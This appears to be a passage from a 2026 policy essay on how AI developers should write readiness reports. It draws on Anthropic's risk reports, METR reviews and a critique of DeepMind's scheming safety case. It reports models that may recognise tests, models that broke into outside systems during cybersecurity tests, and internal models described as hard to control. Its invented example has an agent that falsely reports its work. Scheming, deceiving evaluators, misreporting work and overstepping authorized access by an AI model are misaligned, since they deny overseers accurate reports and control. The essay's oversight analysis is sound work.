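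In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) describes Anthropic's risk decisions as "a function of vibes", although he thinks most of them turn out well. In one biology exercise, for example, graders estimated that the work participants did with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without it, up from 8.4 for the previous model. Mowshowitz agrees that this result didn't reach the threshold for novel weapons, but complains that nobody outside the company knows what number would have.

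### What a deadline removes

Cutting a test short can weaken the evidence without changing the reported result. If testers run 1,000 trials a week without seeing a failure, three weeks of testing rule out a failure rate above 0.1 percent, while one week rules out only a rate above 0.3 percent. In both cases they can truthfully write "no failures found". A short test also can't reveal a fault that appears only on the third day of a project, and AI agents increasingly work on projects that long.

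A deadline seems to have affected Anthropic's August report. The company gave its model Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether a draft section left out or misrepresented anything. The model's review, which took 24 minutes, described the section as largely faithful but one part as "more reassuring than the full record supports". According to The Next Web, Anthropic accepted this as fair and said a fuller response would have been worthwhile with more time. It published the report with the criticism included, so readers could at least see what was unfinished.

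The August report also covers Model 2, an internal model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Model 2 had not been through the full set of tests that Anthropic runs before release, but Anthropic had no plans to release it. Neither example shows that the company shortened the tests of a model it was about to sell.

### Thresholds that move

Between February and August 2026, Anthropic rewrote two of its thresholds. The one for novel biological and chemical weapons used to apply to AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them, and now applies to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic wrote in August that its models may give such people significant help but don't meet the new threshold. On the same evidence, they might well have met the old one.

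There is a good case for the new wording. The old threshold was hard to apply because a textbook can help someone significantly. Anthropic says that rare expert talent is what limits the development of novel weapons, so a threshold based on replacing that talent is closer to the actual danger. The company also argues that its methods must change with new evidence and new uses of models, and it described its policy as "iterative" from the start, according to its policy page. A developer that kept its 2023 definitions would ignore three years of experience.

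Anthropic gives a different reason for dropping its commitment to pause. It now argues that some commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because otherwise it could fall behind less careful rivals. GovAI's first reaction to the new policy was rather negative, but it notes that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguards and promised to match competitors' safeguards if they were more effective and cost about the same.

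NASA's managers also had an argument for deciding that a cracked turbine blade was not a failure. In both cases the new definition may be better, but people adopted it when the old one was becoming inconvenient. That timing alone doesn't prove bad faith, since a vague definition causes trouble only when a model comes close to meeting it.

A company that is learning from evidence should sometimes make revisions that go against its own interests. Anthropic has done so at least twice. It corrected its February rating, and it raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models after incidents in cybersecurity tests, even though it thought its arguments probably still supported the lower rating. The change to its weapons threshold, however, favored the company.

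The other new threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the threshold definitions have become more detailed. According to Cotra's summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic's models reach this threshold when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. People still disagree on whether the models have reached it, although a numerical threshold should be harder to argue about.

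| Source | Judgment in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, August | Research is significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast |
| METR, November, on the models of mid-July | It is plausible that they had already crossed the threshold |
| Anthropic, in its November stock market filing | The company "may imminently meet" it |
| Cotra, November | The company seems to have crossed it already |

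METR gave its judgment in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), where it also agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in its investigation.

Mowshowitz says that METR put the acceleration at about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3. If 1.9 is the middle of METR's range, the chance that the true figure exceeds 2 is probably not far below half. A report that gives only "threshold not met" doesn't distinguish this result from one far below the threshold. Outsiders can't easily settle the question either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers.

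### Bad news inside AI companies

On November 24, 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, who said the models had been difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models. Employees also feared that executives would put profits first, and several thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

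OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. It also said it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

The news story's two dozen sources can't show what share of the staff agrees, because worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter. It's also unclear whether anyone was hiding bad news. One sign would be private views that are gloomier than official ones, but Anthropic's head of alignment had written publicly in September that development was becoming too fast to keep safe. If the employees are right about their executives, the problem is more that leaders ignore bad news (the deaf effect) than that staff withhold it (the mum effect).

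At least one internal disagreement at Anthropic reached the decision-makers. According to Mythos 5's review of the August report, raising the misalignment rating had been "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. The more cautious side won, but no one could have learned of the disagreement from the rating "low" alone.

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 is harder to interpret. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said that Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni had committed a "breach of trust" by violating clear policies on sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company gave no further details.

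Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor. According to the three researchers' letter, he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

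The public evidence isn't enough to decide between these accounts. A company needs rules about confidential information, and an employee who works with outside evaluators may accidentally break one, or may anger a manager without breaking any. But the effect on other employees depends on what they believe happened, much as the students in Park's experiment decided whether to speak up mainly based on the manager's attitude. The three researchers fear that OpenAI's communications about the firings have already made colleagues less willing to disagree openly, which could happen even if OpenAI's account is correct.

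### How far the comparison with NASA and hospitals goes

Engineers studying Starliner could fire its thrusters on the ground, measure the heat and find the swollen seals. NASA didn't understand the shuttle's eroding O-rings or falling foam, but it could investigate them using a well-established science of materials. AI developers have no comparable understanding of how their systems fail. They can't reliably predict which training will make a model deceptive, or when a new ability will appear. Anthropic acknowledges that dangerous abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

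AI models also have short operating records. NASA flew the same basic shuttle for thirty years, while Anthropic introduced Fable 5 in June 2026, Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 in November. Evidence about one version applies to the next only if the two are similar in the ways that matter.

Unlike Shuttle hardware, an AI model can behave differently because it is being tested. Surgical staff, similarly, may work more carefully when they know researchers are watching. Hospitals can use discreet observers or leave cameras running until people stop noticing them. AI developers can also partly read a model's internal state, which nobody can do with a surgeon.

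In other respects, AI is much easier to check than a rocket. The shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew before Challenger's last launch. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, that record was compatible with a risk of up to about 12 percent per flight, and NASA couldn't have afforded thousands more flights to narrow that range. An AI company can run thousands of short trials in a day and repeat them after every change. It can also run them on copies of the model without endangering anyone, provided the test environment is actually isolated.

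A developer can also start with a limited release. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the less restricted Mythos 5 went first to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. The public got Fable 5, which passed questions on some risky topics to an older model. These safeguards were deliberately broad and sometimes caught harmless questions, but they took effect in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. After a government directive recorded in Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic was able to withdraw both models within days of launch. NASA can't recall a rocket after launch, and TSB had practically no way to return to its old system.

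Withdrawing a model stops its future use, but it can't recover stolen weights or undo harm already caused. It also depends on somebody noticing a problem. Anthropic could have turned its bioweapon filters back on at any point in those eleven months if it had known they were off.

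## What would an honest readiness report for an AI deployment contain?

Anthropic could have sent one forbidden request through the contractors' platform and discovered that its bioweapon filters were off there. A good readiness report would make someone responsible for sending that request before anyone relied on the filters. Most parts of such a report already exist in submarine certification, safety cases and the risk reports Anthropic has published since 2025. An executive should be able to read the conclusions on a single front page, followed by the supporting evidence.

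### One decision, for one use

The front page starts by stating which version of the model the company wants to release, to whom, with what tools, and when. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) describe safety cases as a way to inform go/no-go decisions, such as whether a system is "safe enough to deploy in a given way". They acknowledge that many people will use a frontier model for open-ended purposes. A company can't list all of these purposes, but it can state whether the model will run commands on a customer's computer or only answer questions.

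Reviewers struggle to assess a readiness report that doesn't say what decision it supports. In a safety case published in 2025, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reviewed the case in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* and could not tell whether the company had used it to decide on deployment or had written it as research. The case covered "internal deployment", which might have meant a few teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It also left "severe harm" undefined, so the reviewers supplied their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident.

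The decision-maker also needs to know what the model's risk is being compared with. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic separately considers the risk its models add to what other developers' models already pose, and the risk if every developer had models and practices like its own. A model can add little risk because rivals already sell something just as dangerous, so an executive who hears only about the added risk may wrongly conclude that the model is safe.

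### Critical dependencies and exit conditions

The report next gives a short list of critical dependencies, each with an exit condition, the test result required to satisfy it. The team should write and date these conditions before testing begins, so that nobody can loosen them afterward, the way NASA loosened its conditions for turbine blades. The team should also decide beforehand what an inconclusive result means. A test belongs on the front page only if some possible result would stop the release.

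A safety case can help a company find what its safety claim depends on. *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of argument that an AI system won't cause a catastrophe. Each needs different evidence and can stop working for different reasons.

| Argument | What it depends on | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
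| Inability: the model couldn't cause a catastrophe | Tests that bring out everything the model can do | New skills or tools |
| Control: safeguards would stop it | Safeguards that run everywhere and are hard to get around | A filter that somebody switches off |
| Trustworthiness: it could cause harm but wouldn't | Good behavior when the model doesn't suspect a test | Unexplained deception in real use |
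| Deference: credible AI advisers judge it safe | Good reasons to trust the advisers | An adviser that proves wrong or dishonest |

Google DeepMind made an inability argument. It reasoned that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it could both act as stealthily as the most skilled humans and understand its own situation. It then presented tests to show that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities.

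Barrett and colleagues doubt the first step of the company's argument, that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after it installed bad code, which sent out over four million orders in 45 minutes. Neither failure required stealth, only access to an important system. Knight's loss falls below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm, but CrowdStrike's update caused an estimated $2 billion or more in losses in the UK alone, which is enough to challenge the company's premise.

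A list of dependencies based only on Google DeepMind's theory would therefore have covered the model's abilities but not which systems it could change. Someone outside the company should be able to add items to the list.

### Observed, inferred or promised

The report grades the evidence for each item as observed, inferred or promised. Evidence is observed if someone saw the required result under the stated conditions. It is inferred if the conclusion depends on an unchecked assumption, such as TSB's belief that two data centers would work because one did. It is promised if it doesn't exist yet, like the passing test results that TSB's supplier expected.

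The Navy certifies submarines only on objective quality evidence. An AI developer can't always be that strict, because nobody can observe that a model will never help build a weapon. The exit condition for such an item should therefore state which grade of evidence is good enough.

The same test can provide observed evidence for one claim and inferred evidence for another. Barrett and colleagues judged that Google DeepMind's stealth tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini wasn't reliably stealthy on those tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the stealth to do harm in deployment. An executive needs to see how strongly the tests support the second claim.

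Forecasts by staff are also inferred evidence, even if the company surveys them carefully. METR doubted that Anthropic's employees could accurately judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace a junior researcher, because METR's own experiments had shown that people judge AI's effect on their work badly. Anthropic also told respondents that the survey was a main input for "ruling out or in" a danger level, and one heading described abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR recommended neutral wording, more participants and an answer option for probabilities below 1 percent.

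### What belongs on the first page

An honest report would list open items and waivers on the first page, each with a named owner, because summaries tend to drop or soften them. In the summary of its February Risk Report, Anthropic described Opus 4.6 as "far from being able to fully automate" research in key fields. In the body, it claimed only that the model was "not at (or very close to)" that point, which could also be true of a model that is fairly close.

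When a threshold is a number, the front page should print the estimate and its range beside the threshold. In August, Anthropic publicly concluded that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of Anthropic's report put the central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor". Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, so "less than two" was an honest best guess. But METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

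People who object to the release should write their objection themselves, in perhaps a hundred words, and the decision-maker should answer it in writing. If nobody objects, the report should list who was asked. Otherwise a blank section could mean that everyone agreed or that nobody was asked.

The report also needs an expiry date. When Anthropic (2025) finished its first pilot risk report on October 26, 2025, the evidence was 67 days old. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a critique of AI safety cases, objects that people working on them rarely treat a case as something to keep using throughout a system's life.

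A date alone isn't enough, because a model's situation can change overnight. Google DeepMind's argument relied on the absence of certain abilities, but Barrett and colleagues point out that AI developers are deliberately improving some of them. Barrett and colleagues wanted the company to state what behavior would invalidate that argument. A readiness report should also name someone who can withdraw the model without calling a meeting when that behavior appears.

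### An invented example

Suppose a fictional company called Larkfield wants to release a model, Heron 2, on March 2. About 40,000 business customers would use it as an agent that edits and runs code on their systems. Larkfield's project dashboard shows 235 of 250 tasks finished, or 94 percent. The front page of its readiness report, dated February 20, contains this table.

| Critical dependency | Exit condition, set on December 1 | Evidence | Grade | Status |
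|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent does only what users authorize | No serious breach in 3,000 independent tasks | None in 3,000 | Observed | Met |
| 2. Safeguards resist people seeking biological weapons | Outside testers find no general way around them in 400 hours | None found | Observed | Met |
| 3. Filters and monitoring run on every route to the model | A planted request sets off the alarm on all six routes | Alarm on five; the sixth uses the same settings | Inferred | Not met |
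| 4. The model's weights are hard to steal | An outside team fails to copy them in three weeks | The team failed | Observed | Met |
| 5. The agent reports truthfully what it did | At most 5 false reports in 500 tasks | 9 false reports | Observed | Failed |
| 6. The whole system works together | 300 employees use it for two weeks with no unexplained serious incident | Two incidents, both explained | Observed | Met |
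| 7. Staff can withdraw the model | A full rehearsal moves all customers to the old model within an hour | The cloud supplier expects to be ready on February 26 | Promised | Not met |

The overall status can't be better than the status of the weakest critical item, so Heron 2 is not ready. Most of the 15 unfinished tasks on the dashboard are things like translating the manual, and finishing them wouldn't make Heron 2 ready.

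Under the table, a tester has written: "Nine false reports is what our grader caught. It misses about a third." If that's right, the true number is probably 13 or 14. The executive in charge has replied that two people will read all 500 records by hand, which should give a more accurate count.

Item 3 might take an afternoon. The owner sends a planted request through the sixth route, and if the alarm goes off, the item is met. If it doesn't, Larkfield has found the kind of fault that Anthropic missed for eleven months. Item 7 will take longer, because the rehearsal still has to take place after the supplier is ready on February 26.

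Item 5 would require the most work. Larkfield would have to retrain Heron 2 to make it more truthful, and engineers would then have to repeat the tests for items 1, 2 and 6, because the existing results came from the model before retraining. The Navy likewise requires new evidence after mechanics open a certified system. Larkfield will almost certainly miss the March 2 date.

Larkfield could instead consider a more limited release, with Heron 2 as an assistant that proposes changes to code but can't run anything. Programmers would read each change themselves and depend much less on the model's account of its work, so item 5 might no longer be critical. This differs from loosening a threshold because Larkfield would remove the model's ability to run code along with the requirement. Larkfield should still write a new report for the new decision and attach the old verdict.

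The front page also lets an executive question the items that passed. By the rule of three, 3,000 clean tasks are compatible with a breach rate of up to 0.1 percent. If customers run a million tasks a day, that could mean 1,000 serious breaches daily, so the December condition should probably have been stricter.

### What outside reviewers found

No AI developer is known to publish a front page like Larkfield's, but reviewers have tested some of its parts. Most of this work concerns Anthropic, because it published risk reports and let METR examine them. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) came first, followed by its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6, and two reviews of Anthropic's sections on automated research.

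| Review | What Anthropic argued about | What the reviewers concluded |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Agreed with the low rating |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but found several supporting claims weak |
| May 2026 | Opus 4.6 automating research | Agreed with the rating, but found the evidence inadequate |
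| November 2026 | Models of mid-July automating research | Agreed that the risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the warning threshold |

METR's main disagreement with Anthropic in March was about how sensitive Anthropic's alignment tests were. Opus 4.6 might have recognized the tests, and they had missed some minor misbehavior. METR said it would have been less confident in the rating if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. In May, METR wrote that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence.

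Both times, METR relied partly on the model's record after its release. Larkfield's front page would have listed that missing evidence as an open item, with a short expiry date so that somebody checked the early results.

Thorough reviews also take longer than companies like to wait. METR began its official review of the automated research section on March 6 and published it on May 8. Barrett and colleagues needed about four person-months, spread over three months, for one round of comments. Six people working full time could in principle do that in three weeks, but only if they had the documents and could divide the work well.

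A quicker evaluation can still be useful if its limits are clear. Before the release of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had access to the model for ten business days and tested it on five tasks. METR stated in its summary that the work was not meant to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds and did not assess the model's alignment. It also disclosed that Anthropic could edit the summary's text. Without those statements, readers might have taken METR's name in the system card as approval.

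Anthropic had even more power over some other reviews. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. A veto can still make reviewers cautious or keep a harsh review from being published, so METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but no general veto.

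In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it for money. But better access also gave Anthropic more to redact, and it heavily redacted METR's November assessment of research speed. METR was still free to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

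Preparing for an outside review can uncover missed evidence before the reviewer reads anything. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 test records for cases in which its models had reached the real internet and broken into other organizations' systems, and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that, while collecting material for METR, staff found a set of records the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

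Outside review remains largely the company's choice. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* notes that in the policy Anthropic promised only to "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive public reviews. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested a review of the August report, but The Next Web reported that it had not.

### Does candor punish the honest company?

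Critics can use a company's disclosures against it, and a company that never looks for failures has none to disclose. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, called what the company had disclosed about the break-ins "troubling on its own terms". The office also noted that Anthropic began checking its records two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

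The same dates also suggest that OpenAI's disclosure led a competitor to look for a problem it hadn't known about. Everyone benefits from such a disclosure, but most of the harm falls on the company that makes it. A law requiring every large developer to publish the same front page could change that in a way a better template can't, because an honest company would at least be compared with others that had to answer the same questions.

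Mandatory disclosure might also tempt companies not to look for problems. METR acknowledged this in a proposal about what developers should share, according to a summary by PulseAugur. Larkfield's table reduces the temptation because an untested item counts as unmet, but it doesn't help with a danger that the company has kept off the list. Barrett and colleagues similarly worried that publishing criticism of a safety case would discourage developers from sharing the next one.

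### Would the details help attackers?

A company can usually publish an item's status without publishing the method. Readers of Larkfield's report could learn that outside testers failed to get around the bioweapon safeguards in 400 hours, without learning what they tried. If the testers had succeeded, Larkfield could have told the decision-maker at once and the public after repairing the safeguards. Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers disclose that withheld evidence exists, explain its role in the argument, and show it to trusted reviewers where possible.

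This answers the objection about attackers fairly well, but not the worry about helping competitors that led to Anthropic's November redactions. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that outsiders should have to trust evaluators not to lie, but shouldn't have to trust their judgment on hard scientific questions. When a company removes most of the best evidence, outsiders have to trust that judgment too.

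### Would companies game the template?

They probably would, and some methods are easy to foresee. For example, Larkfield could keep repeating the test for item 5 without improving the model. If Heron 2 really makes false reports in 9 of every 500 tasks, it has about an 11 percent chance of passing any one retest by luck, and about a 45 percent chance of passing at least one of five. The report should therefore list every attempt.

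A company can also choose easy exit conditions or leave a dangerous item off the list. Outside reviewers can catch some of this if they see the conditions before testing starts and can add items to the list. They can also repeat a few tests themselves, which is the only one of these defenses likely to expose invented results like those from the Tacoma foundry.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the published policies of twelve developers against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in AI and other industries. The scores are useful for comparing commitments, but a company could raise its score by writing a better policy without changing how it tests its models.

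Cotra has a deeper objection to structured safety claims. She thinks the science of losing control of AI is so immature that companies' current claims are too vague to verify, and that investigators should concentrate on producing much more evidence. A table of seven items may indeed give the false impression that somebody knows the right seven. The template doesn't solve this problem. Larkfield could add a line for dangers it doesn't know how to test, but nobody could write a convincing exit condition for that line.

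### Would the weakest-item rule stop every release?

A long list of exit conditions could block sound models from deployment. Suppose each condition wrongly fails a sound model 5 percent of the time, independently of the others. With seven conditions, about 30 percent of sound models would fail at least one. With fifty, 92 percent would. The list should therefore contain only conditions whose failure could make the whole deployment unsafe, and the company should decide in advance when to allow a retest.

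The rule can also be too lenient. If seven items all pass but each leaves a 1 percent chance of serious harm, the combined chance is almost 7 percent. Somebody still has to judge the combined risk, and Larkfield's two-week trial of the whole system can catch only problems that appear in that time.

An executive can still release a system that is "not ready" under the rule. Larkfield's chief executive could sign a waiver for item 7, for example if Heron 2 fixed a security flaw that criminals were already exploiting. The front page would then read "not ready, released under a waiver", followed by the executive's name, the reason and the date by which staff must complete the rehearsal. It should also show how many of Larkfield's earlier releases went ahead under waivers. If nine of the last ten did, customers should assume that Larkfield's exit conditions rarely stop a release.
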